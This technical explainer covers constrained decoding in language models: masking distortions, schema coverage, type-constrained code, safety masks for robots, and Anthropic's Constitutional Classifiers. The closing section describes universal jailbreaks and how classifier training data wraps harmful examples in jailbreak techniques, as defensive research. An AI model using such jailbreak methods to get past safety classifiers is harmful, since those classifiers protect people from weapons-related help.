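The most common cause of invalid output is probably the length limit. Constrained decoding keeps the text completable at every step, but generation may stop before the text is complete. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, by Dang, Song and colleagues, gives the example of a weather request in which the model keeps opening new brackets until it runs out of tokens. In the paper's function-calling tests, where a model requests an action from another program in JSON, ordinary masking produced valid output in 95.26% of cases, even though the system developed four candidate replies in parallel.

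A mask that also counts the remaining tokens raised this to 100%. If the refund text is `{"refund":5` and there is room for one more token, the mask allows only `}` and `0}`. It made the model 10% slower than no masking, compared with 8% for an ordinary mask. The output always has the right format, but it can have the wrong content. A model that was about to write 550 may have to stop at 5, and the payment program would accept that amount, whereas it would have rejected the unfinished text.

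A model can also reach a dead end, where no token leads to a valid ending. Suppose the shop allows only refunds of $0 and $57, and the ten-token vocabulary stays the same. An engine that checks characters would allow `5` as the start of 57, but no token contains a 7, so the model can't continue. An engine that also checks whether the tokens can spell a valid ending would remove `5` from the start. The model still could never give a $57 refund, so the decoder would be sound but not complete. Koo and colleagues note the same problem when a vocabulary has tokens only for digits and the output must be a hexadecimal number, which can also use the letters A to F. This is rare in practice because most modern vocabularies have a token for every character.

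An engine may also misread the schema or ignore part of it. Suppose the shop sets a maximum refund of $100, but the engine doesn't support maximums and silently drops the rule. It will then allow `{"refund":5000}`, although the developer believes that the mask makes this impossible. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on a collection of about 9,600 real schemas, and they distinguish three kinds of coverage:

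- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the test actually obeyed the schema.
- True coverage is the share for which the engine allows exactly the outputs that the schema permits.

Developers care about true coverage, but tests cannot measure it directly because most schemas permit infinitely many outputs. The researchers instead divide empirical coverage by declared coverage to get a compliance rate, which estimates how far developers can trust an engine once it has accepted a schema. If an engine accepts 90 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 81 of those, its compliance rate is 90%.

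The best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's engines generally had the lowest coverage but very high compliance rates, because they reject schemas that they can't enforce. This policy is safer because an error message tells the developer that there is no guarantee. However, the compliance rates may overstate how well the engines enforce schemas, because the test produced only one output per schema and a model often follows a simple schema without any mask. An engine that ignored a rule could therefore pass by chance.

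Park and colleagues also found bugs in existing engines. Some engines masked tokens that the grammar permits, and some never finished preparing for simple grammars. These bugs only block valid output. Bugs that let invalid output through are more dangerous, and a developer can guard against them by running the finished reply through a separate validator and rejecting it if it fails. This check also catches replies cut off at the length limit.

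Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once, so masking one token at a time doesn't work for them. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character decimal number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the positions independently can produce "..". The paper's method uses a finite automaton to draw the tokens for all positions together from the valid combinations. On one set of function-calling tasks, it raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always produced its most probable output, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling.

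### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask can guarantee a valid format and still make the model favor valid replies that it would rarely produce without the mask. Suppose a model begins its reply with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without the mask, only 1% of the replies that begin with A would satisfy the grammar, while all of those that begin with B would.

The mask can't remove A at the first step, because A can still lead to a valid reply. The model therefore chooses A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into the continuation that had a 1% chance. The correctly filtered distribution g keeps only the valid replies in their original proportions. They have a total probability of

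Z = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109,

so g gives A a probability of 0.009/0.109, or about 8.3%.

| Valid reply | Without a filter | Step-by-step masking | Correctly filtered, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Begins with B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |

Masking distorts the odds because it rescales at every step. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t. A valid reply y then has the masked probability

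a(y)/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The formula for g divides every reply's probability by the same number, Z, which keeps their relative odds the same. The masked formula divides by a product that can differ between replies. The product is 1 × 0.01 for replies that begin with A, so their probability rises a hundredfold, and 1 × 1 for replies that begin with B, so their probability doesn't change.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a mask leads a model to write the wrong function. A programmer wants to calculate the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a popular software library. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a function that this version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which raises a matrix to a power. With a mask that permits only existing functions, the model writes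 `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time and the correct function only 20.12% of the time, although it originally gave the correct function a much higher probability. This happens because `matrix_power` begins with the same tokens as the obsolete function. The mask lets the model write `matrix_` and then removes `rank`, which had a probability of 99.59% at that point.

This matters for safety because programs often act on valid output automatically. An invalid function name causes an error that someone will notice, whereas a valid call to the wrong function may simply run. In the example with A and B, masking raised the probability of the valid reply that begins with A from 0.9% to 90%. If that reply were harmful, masking would have made it a hundred times as likely.

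Distortion can also ruin ordinary text. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", and masked every token that contained it. The model kept starting words it couldn't finish, producing phrases such as "lf understnding". In places it used Cyrillic letters that look like "a".

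### Why no fast model can always match g

To draw from g one token at a time, a program would have to multiply the model's probability for each next token by the chance that the finished text will be valid if that token is chosen. In the example, this turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.009 and 0.1, which are in the right proportion. An ordinary mask replaces any chance above zero with 1.

The exact chance is hard to compute because it depends on everything the model might write later. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a filter forbids the word "malaria", so g assigns a lower probability from the start to a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something.

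Their impossibility theorem shows that the problem has no general solution, assuming P ≠ NP. This assumption means roughly that some puzzles are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. A computation is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. If P ≠ NP, there is a fast token-by-token model a and a fast filter rule b such that no fast token-by-token model has the distribution g.

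The proof uses a type of logic puzzle known as 3SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on variables that are each either true or false, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. For example:

- x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true.
- x₁ is false, or x₃ is false.

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies both conditions. Setting only x₂ to true fails the first. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method can quickly decide whether every large puzzle has a solution. The argument then goes as follows:

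1. Let the model a write any puzzle followed by any proposed solution, right or wrong, each with a positive probability.
2. Let b check the solution, so that b(y) = 1 only if it is right. The filtered distribution g then contains only puzzles with correct solutions.
3. Suppose a fast token-by-token model had exactly this distribution. It would never begin a reply with an unsolvable puzzle, because no correct solution could follow.
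4. To find out whether a puzzle has a solution, one could give that puzzle to the model as the beginning of a reply and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The result would be positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it doesn't.
5. This would decide every 3SAT puzzle quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

The theorem rules out only methods that are fast in all cases and never discard anything, so rejection sampling can still produce exactly g. It doesn't show that any particular JSON schema is hard. For simple statistical models that predict each word from the previous few, a program can compute g exactly by combining the model with a finite automaton. Large language models use all the preceding text, and Kim and colleagues know of no comparable method for them, even for a rule as simple as banning one word.

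### The link between fidelity and acceptance rate

Their other theorem is more encouraging. Suppose a developer trains a model a′ to imitate g, then draws replies from a′ and rejects those that fail the filter. Let g′ be the resulting distribution and AR the acceptance rate, the share of replies from a′ that pass. Then

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − ln AR,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The proof is short. Filtering divides the probability of every permitted reply by AR, so g′(y) = a′(y)/AR. It follows that

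ln(g(y)/a′(y)) = ln(g(y)/g′(y)) − ln AR,

and averaging both sides over replies drawn from g gives the theorem.

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so neither can exceed the total on the left. As the developer trains a′ to be closer to g, the total shrinks, which lowers the limits on how much the output can differ from g and how much time the program can waste on rejected replies.

In the experiment with the word "amazing", g′ is exactly g for the original model, so the divergence is zero and the total comes entirely from rejections. With an acceptance rate of 0.0023, it is −ln 0.0023 ≈ 6.1. Kim and colleagues report a divergence of 0.63 and an acceptance rate of 0.416 after training, which give a total of 0.63 − ln 0.416 ≈ 1.51.

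The theorem also explains why a high acceptance rate alone isn't a sign of quality. Kim and colleagues could raise the acceptance rate without any training by telling the model in the prompt to use "amazing", but the filtered texts differed greatly from g. They tended to use the word near the beginning and were vaguer and more similar to each other. Another shortcut let the model write freely and forced "amazing" in as the last token if it hadn't appeared. Every text passed the filter, but the divergence from g was 6.06, almost ten times that of the trained system.

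### Repairs for distortion

Other methods are designed to reduce distortion without training a new model. ASAp, for example, records each invalid reply it generates and subtracts that reply's probability before starting again from the beginning. AprAD, a method by Melcer and colleagues, also records invalid replies, but it usually goes back only a few tokens. This takes less computation but leaves some distortion.

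One comparison of the methods used a toy model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. In one test, the only valid strings were AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA, so g gives each a probability of 25%. Step-by-step masking should produce BAA half the time, because the first letter is equally likely to be A or B, and BAA is the only valid string that starts with B.

| Method | Divergence from g | Model runs per token of output |
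|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.177 | 1.67 |
| AprAD | 0.052 | 2.14 |
| ASAp | 0.000 | 3.64 |

This version of masking needs more than one run per token because it looks only one token ahead and has to backtrack from dead ends. The more strings a rule excludes, the more ASAp has to discover by trial and error, so it can become very slow on long texts with strict rules.

AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, backtracks when most of what the model would have written turns out to be invalid. In the PyTorch case, the correct probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55% once `matrix_rank` is found to be invalid. AdapTrack therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise switches to another token. On a test the researchers built around outdated function names, AdapTrack produced up to 4.6 times as many correct completions as masking. On two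 general programming tests, the improvement was at most 8%, which suggests that severe distortion is uncommon in everyday code.

Dang, Song and colleagues estimate the chance of a valid ending in advance, using a much simpler model that imitates the language model. With 16 candidate replies in parallel, the method raised accuracy on function calls from 69.7% to 71.6%, but each token took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints. That may not be worthwhile for an application that makes many routine calls.

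### Effects on answer quality

Many developers suspect that forcing a model to write JSON makes its answers worse. The findings from 2025 and 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to, because the prompt and the mask can each affect answer quality.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of the mask. They gave ten models questions in maths, science and logic under three conditions: a free-form reply, a prompt that requested a format such as JSON or XML, and the same prompt with a mask. Across six open models, requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The table shows the changes for some of the models, in percentage points, averaged over all the tasks and formats.

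| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |

The newer commercial models lost no accuracy when they had to use a format but decoding was not masked. Masking hurt GPT-5.4 nano, but only in formats other than JSON. Its maths accuracy fell by 59 points with masked XML and rose by 2 points with masked JSON.

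Most of the loss in the open models seems to come from having to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. Letting the model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of that loss. The same was true of writing quality. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 6.8 points when it had to write directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, but by only 0.5 when it wrote plain text first and then reformatted it.

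In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the correct answer's original probability by a product of numbers between 0 and 1, so that probability can only rise or stay the same. The proof requires that the grammar permits the correct answer and that the model never reaches a dead end.

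The result is consistent with the distortion that Li and colleagues found. In the PyTorch case, masking did raise the probability of the correct function, from 19.21% to 20.12%, but a correct filter would have raised it to at least 45%. Masking gave nearly all of the freed probability to a wrong answer, and the theorem doesn't limit how likely wrong answers can become.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, masks helped most when they contained information about the answer. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, a mask that allowed only four-letter answers helped more than one that only enforced the format. Across the letter tasks, masks with this kind of information raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Geng and colleagues also found small gains of up to 4% from constrained decoding. But constraining how a model reasons can reduce accuracy. Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to begin with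 "Let's think step by step" lowered its score on competition maths by 6.6%.

### Harmful output in a valid format

Most schemas in practice have at least one free-text field. In some experiments, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made the answer field plain text so that the model could give any answer. A schema like `{"answer": text}` does not restrict content. Any text that the model could write without the mask, including instructions for making a weapon, can appear between the quotation marks once the program escapes special characters such as line breaks for JSON. The mask guarantees the output's format, but the harm predicate H can still be 1.

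Narrower fields do rule out some harm, but they leave whatever harm fits inside them.

| What the schema permits | What it rules out | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in free text | Text outside the JSON object | Any dangerous text, as the answer |
| A refund of any whole number | Text and negative amounts | A refund of $90,000 |
| A refund from 0 to 100 | Refunds above $100 | $100 for a customer who bought nothing |
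| "Urgent: true" or "urgent: false" | Everything else | "False" for a patient with chest pain |

A better grammar can't fix the last two rows, because the right value depends on facts outside the reply. A program could look up the customer's order and set the maximum refund accordingly, but that check relies on the shop's records, not just the form of the text. The medical field also has no "unknown" value, so the model has to give a definite answer even if the patient has said almost nothing.

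The stakes are higher if the output is a tool call, an instruction that another program carries out. A model that manages files might produce this:

`{"tool":"delete_file","path":"/home/anna/thesis.docx"}`

A call to delete a file is valid if the schema includes a tool for deleting files and allows any path. The decoding mask therefore permits the call whether the user asked to delete the file or to back it up, although deleting it would be disastrous in the second case.

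A grammar chosen by a user can also push a model towards harmful output, so a service that accepts users' grammars needs additional safeguards.

Grammars are most useful for safety when they limit which actions a model can request. Park and colleagues mention grammars that restrict a program to a given set of function names. If a file manager's grammar doesn't include `delete_file`, no prompt can make the model call it, which is a stronger guarantee than an instruction not to delete anything. But the developer has to consider what the remaining tools can do. A tool that overwrites files can still destroy their contents, and a tool that runs any command can still delete them.

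## Constraints on what generated code and robot actions do

A grammar can stop a model from requesting `delete_file`, but it can't check what a permitted program or action will do. In programming and robotics, some of these effects can be defined exactly. A compiler can determine whether a program ever treats text as a number, and a geometric calculation can determine whether a robot is inside a forbidden zone. A decoder can enforce such rules as strictly as it enforces a grammar. But an exactly defined rule may still not match what people want, and a robot's decoder also has to predict what each action will do.

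### Checking an unfinished program

Rules about meaning usually apply to finished programs, whereas a decoder has to accept or reject each token while the program is incomplete. In many languages, `1 + name` is an error if `name` is text, but the model may be about to write `1 + name.length`, which adds two numbers.

ChopChop, the system by Nagy and colleagues, handles this with a monitor, which checks whether the text so far can still become a permitted program. The text so far, w, is completable under the filter rule b if b(wv) = 1 for some continuation v. A monitor is sound if every text it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable text. The table applies these definitions to the toy task of writing a sum of odd integers with an even total.

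| Text so far | Completable? | Sound and complete monitor | Unsound monitor | Incomplete monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1+2` | yes, for example as `1+21` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `1+2+` | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |

An unsound monitor only wastes time on programs that can't be validly completed, because the final check rejects them, but an incomplete monitor prevents the model from writing some valid programs. With a complete monitor and top-k sampling, the model can still write every valid program it could write without the constraint, and is at least as likely to write each one.

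ChopChop's monitor decides about `1+2` in four steps:

1. It lists the possible readings of the text. The 2 may be a whole number or the first digit of a longer one.
2. For each reading, it describes the set of all programs that could result. The set is infinite but has a short description, because every sum is either one integer or a shorter sum plus one more integer.
3. It removes the programs that contain an even integer. This rules out 2 as a whole number but leaves longer numbers that end in an odd digit, such as 21.
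4. It removes the programs with an odd total. Since 1 + 21 = 22 remains, the monitor accepts `1+2`.

### Rewriting a formula without changing its result

In a more realistic task, a model has to make a formula easier to read without changing its result. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing. ChopChop therefore uses a narrower test, which counts two formulas as equivalent if a fixed list of arithmetic rules, such as x + y = y + x, can turn one into the other.

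One of the formulas was `start + (end - start) * scale`. With only a grammar to constrain it, the model CodeLlama-7B multiplied `start` and `end` by `scale` in two separate `let` lines, which give names to intermediate results. It then subtracted the first product from the second but did not add `start`. The grammar allows this, but the result is wrong. If `start` is 10, `end` is 14 and `scale` is 2, the original gives 18 and the new version gives 28 − 20 = 8.

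After each finished `let` line, ChopChop's monitor adds a rule that the new name and its formula are interchangeable. It accepts the text up to the end of the subtraction because adding `+ start` would make the text equivalent to the original. It blocks the end-of-text token there, so the model has to continue.

The grammar alone also let the model write plain English. In this small language, a row of words counts as a function followed by its inputs, so a sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version" was a valid program. The equivalence rule blocked it because its words were undefined variables.

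Nagy and colleagues tested three code models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 10 rewriting tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks. They ran each task at five temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The table shows totals across all models and temperatures.

| Constraint | Equivalent formulas, out of 150 | TypeScript programs that compiled, out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 781 |
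| Grammar only | 39 | 651 |
| Grammar and meaning | 124 | 932 |

On the TypeScript tasks, using the grammar alone gave worse results than using no constraint. The grammar covers only part of TypeScript, so it also blocks valid programs that use other features.

Even with the full constraint, some runs ran out of time or tokens. For TypeScript, ChopChop's monitor is complete but not sound, and no monitor for this problem can be both. In one case, a model declared a constant and later began writing code to change it. The monitor can block the change, but by then the rest of the program usually depends on it. The model may then generate blank space, comments or ever longer arithmetic until time runs out. The checks also slow generation. For CodeLlama-13B, they added 107 to 173 milliseconds per TypeScript token, which normally took 81.

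### Type-safe code

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a monitor that supports more of TypeScript. In the comparison by Nagy and colleagues, it produced 1,035 programs that compiled, against ChopChop's 932. The monitor enforces types, which are labels such as "number" or "string" (a piece of text) that determine what a program may do with a value. In the code that Mündler and colleagues examined, about 94% of compile errors were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors, so a grammar can prevent very few compile errors.

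In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects a string. CodeLlama 34B would continue with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but causes a type error. The monitor searches for a way to turn a number into a string and finds that every number has a `toString` function that returns one. It therefore blocks `, 10)` and allows `.toString()`, which the model then writes.

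The researchers had six open models write 6,120 solutions to standard programming tasks. Without a constraint, 540 didn't compile. Perfect syntax would have fixed 48 of these, while the type constraint reduced the number of failures to 211. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the model got stuck in a loop after the monitor blocked a token.

The constraint had a much smaller effect on whether programs worked. When models wrote programs from a description, the share that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average. For CodeLlama 34B on one set of tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 43.4%. The gain was larger, at 37%, when models repaired programs that didn't compile.

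Mündler and colleagues used the constraint only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. Those programs would have failed their tests anyway, so this procedure could not lower the scores.

Constraints can also come from a service's documentation. A program that uses Google Calendar, for instance, has to send its requests to the right web address with arguments the service recognises. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically converted machine-readable descriptions of such services into constraints. These eliminated illegal addresses, request types and arguments, and raised the share of correct requests by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the request the prompt already contained. However, the constraints allow any request the service accepts, including one that cancels the wrong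 meeting.

### A well-typed program that deletes the wrong file

Suppose a user asks for a function that deletes the older of two files. The function `modified` returns the time of a file's last change as a number, with larger numbers for later times. A model writes:

```
function deleteOlder(a: string, b: string): void {
  if (modified(a) < modified(b)) deleteFile(b);
  else deleteFile(a);
}
```

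If the user last changed file `a` in March and file `b` in June, `modified(a)` is the smaller number and the program deletes `b`, the newer file. The types are all correct, since the file names are strings and the times are numbers. Swapping the two deletions would fix the program without changing any types, so a type constraint accepts both versions.

An equivalence constraint could catch the deletion of an important file, but only if someone had already written a correct version of the code to compare with. A developer could also make the types stricter by defining a separate type for temporary files and letting `deleteFile` accept nothing else. The type checker would then block every other deletion, as long as no other part of the program labels an important file as temporary.

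### When the constraint forbids good programs

A constraint can also prevent a model from writing a correct program. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, analyse this with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

- The model language contains the programs that the model has a real chance of writing.
- The target language contains the programs that the developer wants, which in this study means all valid programs in TypeScript or another chosen language.
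- The constrained language contains the programs that the constraint allows.

They define alignment as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. They also apply soundness and completeness to the constraint itself, which is sound if it allows only target programs and complete if it allows all of them. The table shows how the result depends on which of the three sets contain a program.

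| Program | Model likely to write it | Valid TypeScript | Constraint allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary valid program | yes | yes | yes | no problem |
| Type error, with a constraint on grammar only | yes | no | yes | the error gets through |
| Valid program with an unsupported feature | yes | yes | no | the model has to write something else |

The researchers tested Mündler and colleagues' constraint on the same six models, but applied it to every program from the start. In 22 of 24 comparisons, significantly more programs passed their tests without the constraint. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of tasks without it and 72.3% with it. The two studies don't really conflict, because Mündler and colleagues never applied the constraint to programs that already compiled.

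The constraint's main weakness is that it doesn't support some common features of TypeScript, such as calling a function before defining it. In one task, a program had to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) up to a given number. Without the constraint, a model wrote a correct solution that called `isPalindrome` before defining it. With the constraint, the mask blocked the rest of the name after `is`, and the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. This program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached a limit. The constraint would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it.

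Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs that the constraint accepts. The training raised Qwen2.5-32B's constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%.

For a cleaner test, they used TOML, a simple settings format with lines such as `port = 80`. They wrote a grammar that allows all valid TOML, then made stricter versions that each forbid one feature. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the correct answer.

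| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. Forbidding the space before the equals sign cut the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. The stricter grammar could still express everything, since `port=80` and `port = 80` mean the same thing, but the model ran out of time or tokens in 97% of its attempts.

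That was the worst result in the study. The same rule hardly affected Qwen2.5-32B, and forbidding comments harmed none of the models. The size of a restriction is evidently a poor guide to how much harm it does, so a developer has to test each constraint with the model that will use it.

### Keeping a robot out of a zone

Some robots run on models similar to language models. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug", then assigns a probability to each of a few actions, such as moving forward or turning. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) masks these actions the way other decoders mask tokens.

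They write their safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. In the table, R₁ means "the robot is in zone 1". G means "always", U means "until", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇒ means "if … then".

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter zone 1 or zone 2 | G(¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂) |
| Stay out of zone 2 until you have reached zone 1 | G(¬R₂) ∨ (¬R₂ U R₁) |
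| Once you leave zone 0, never return | G(R₀ ⇒ G(¬R₀ ⇒ G¬R₀)) |
| Always stay inside zone 1 or zone 2 | G(R₁ ∨ R₂) |

These rules concern the robot's position, and the name of an action is not enough to tell where the robot will end up. SafeDec therefore needs a motion model, a formula that predicts the next position from the current one and the action. Before each step, SafeDec predicts the position each action would lead to, adds it to the path so far, and masks the action if the extended path would break a rule.

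Suppose the robot moves 20 centimetres per step and a forbidden zone begins 15 centimetres ahead. The model gives "forward" a probability of 0.7, "turn left" 0.2 and "turn right" 0.1. Moving forward would put the robot 5 centimetres inside the zone, so the mask removes that action. The probabilities of turning left and right rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

Kapoor and colleagues tested three robot models in simulated homes with randomly placed zones. They compared the mask with a simpler filter that replaces a forbidden action with a default one, such as turning on the spot. They also tried a softer version of SafeDec that raises the scores of safer actions by a finite amount. The table gives the range across the three models for the rule against entering forbidden zones.

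| Method | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72–77% | 82–82.5% |
| Default action | 100% | 72–78.5% |
| Mask | 100% | 72.5–81% |
| Softer version | 83–93% | 76–83.5% |

Only the mask and the default action made the robots obey the rule in every run. The robots completed slightly more tasks with the mask than with the default action, because the model's own probabilities determined which of the remaining actions they took. The mask reduced task success more under some other rules. When one model had to stay inside permitted zones, its success rate fell from 81% to 67.5%.

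### Deadlines and dead ends

Checking one step ahead is enough for "never enter this zone", because the step into the zone is the one that breaks the rule. It isn't enough for "reach a charger within 60 steps", because a robot could wander without breaking that rule until it was too far away to arrive in time.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, solve this with a second controller designed only to satisfy the rule. For each possible action, their program simulates the robot taking that action and the second controller then taking over. If the simulated robot misses the deadline, the program sets the action's probability to zero. Suppose the charger is 39 steps away and the robot has 40 steps left. Moving one step away from the charger would leave the robot 40 steps from it with only 39 steps left, so the program forbids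 that move.

A robot can also obey a safety rule and still have no way to finish its task. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) adapted the softer version of SafeDec and tested it in six combinations of task and model. It reduced the safety cost, a score for unsafe events, by 36% to 88%, but lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. The runs were also shorter, which gave the robot less time to do damage.

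Their own method usually leaves the model's choice unchanged. It intervenes after warning signs, such as an attempt to repeat a failed move, and favours alternatives that seem more likely to lead to a safe finish. This reduced the safety cost by 2% to 58%, and the success rate never fell by more than 2.5 points. In one search for an apple, the original model failed with a safety cost of 23, and the softer SafeDec gave up with a cost of 3. The new method found the apple, but its safety cost of 11 shows that it doesn't guarantee safety.

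### Errors in the model of the world

A decoder can compute exactly what text a new token will produce, but it can only predict where an action will leave a robot. Suppose the robot in the earlier example is 15 centimetres from the forbidden zone, but its positioning system puts it 25 centimetres away. SafeDec predicts that a 20-centimetre step towards the zone will end 5 centimetres outside it and allows the step, but the robot ends up 5 centimetres inside. The mask gives probability zero to actions that are predicted to break the rule, and these may differ from the actions that would actually break it.

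SafeDec uses a simple motion model, which assumes that the robot moves in the direction it faces and turns by a set angle. Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step and found that the robots broke the rules only slightly more often. But random errors partly cancel out over many steps, so a consistent error, such as a map that misplaces the zone, could be much worse.

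A decoder can use feedback to correct some errors. Nguyen and colleagues randomly changed the strength of a robot's movements and gave the decoder data on how each movement had differed from the command. The average safety cost was 9.7% lower than without this data, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Yüksel and Aksaray's guarantee has stricter conditions. It requires a known motion model with no randomness, a known floor plan and surroundings that don't change, so it wouldn't cover a home where a child might run in front of the robot. The safety layer in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) also needs the robot's current state, a model of its motion and an exact formula for the constraint.

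Even with perfect predictions, the mask prevents only the harms that its formula covers. A formula that keeps a robot out of a kitchen, for example, does not stop it from knocking over a vase in the hall. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote rules for a benchmark that penalises robots for unsafe contact with fragile or dangerous objects. The mask reduced the average safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015 for a model already trained for safety, but only from 0.192 to 0.115 for another model. Because the mask blocks every violation it predicts, the remaining cost must come from events that either the motion model or the rules missed.

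## Anthropic's trained output classifiers

Unlike a forbidden zone on a floor plan, text that would help someone build a weapon has no known formula to define it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore trains separate networks, called Constitutional Classifiers, to recognise such text, and its system stops any reply that they score too high. The published versions guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

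A trained classifier can give an output probability zero, just as a word list can. But its definition of forbidden text is encoded in learned weights, which people can't simply read as they can a word list, so Anthropic has to test how well that definition matches real harm.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks rather than block every harmful sentence. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful.

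### From written rules to a trained network

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules that define which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes methods for acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules on permitted content, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

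The researchers turn the rules into a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions that fall under each rule.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise teach the classifier that a refusal is harmful.
3. Programs multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
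4. The researchers add harmless questions and answers, which they collect from contractors and not from Claude's users.
5. They fine-tune one language model to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new training data instead of collecting and labeling thousands of dangerous texts by hand.

### Scoring a reply as it streams

Chatbots show their text as they write it, so the output classifier has to assess a reply before it is complete. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, as a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the reply.

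Suppose a toy classifier is meant to stop recipes for toad soup. The table shows what two thresholds would do to one reply.

| Text so far | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toad soup | 0.30 | continues | continues |
| Toad soup begins | 0.55 | stops | continues |
| Toad soup begins with a large pot | 0.85 | – | stops |

The lower threshold stops the recipe sooner, but it would also stop the harmless sentence "Toad soup begins to appear in medieval satires", which starts with the same three words.

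If s(y₁…yₜ) is the score after t tokens and τ is the threshold, the filter rule is

b(y) = 1 if s(y₁…yₜ) ≤ τ for every t, and 0 otherwise.

One high score is enough to block a reply, however innocent the rest would have been.

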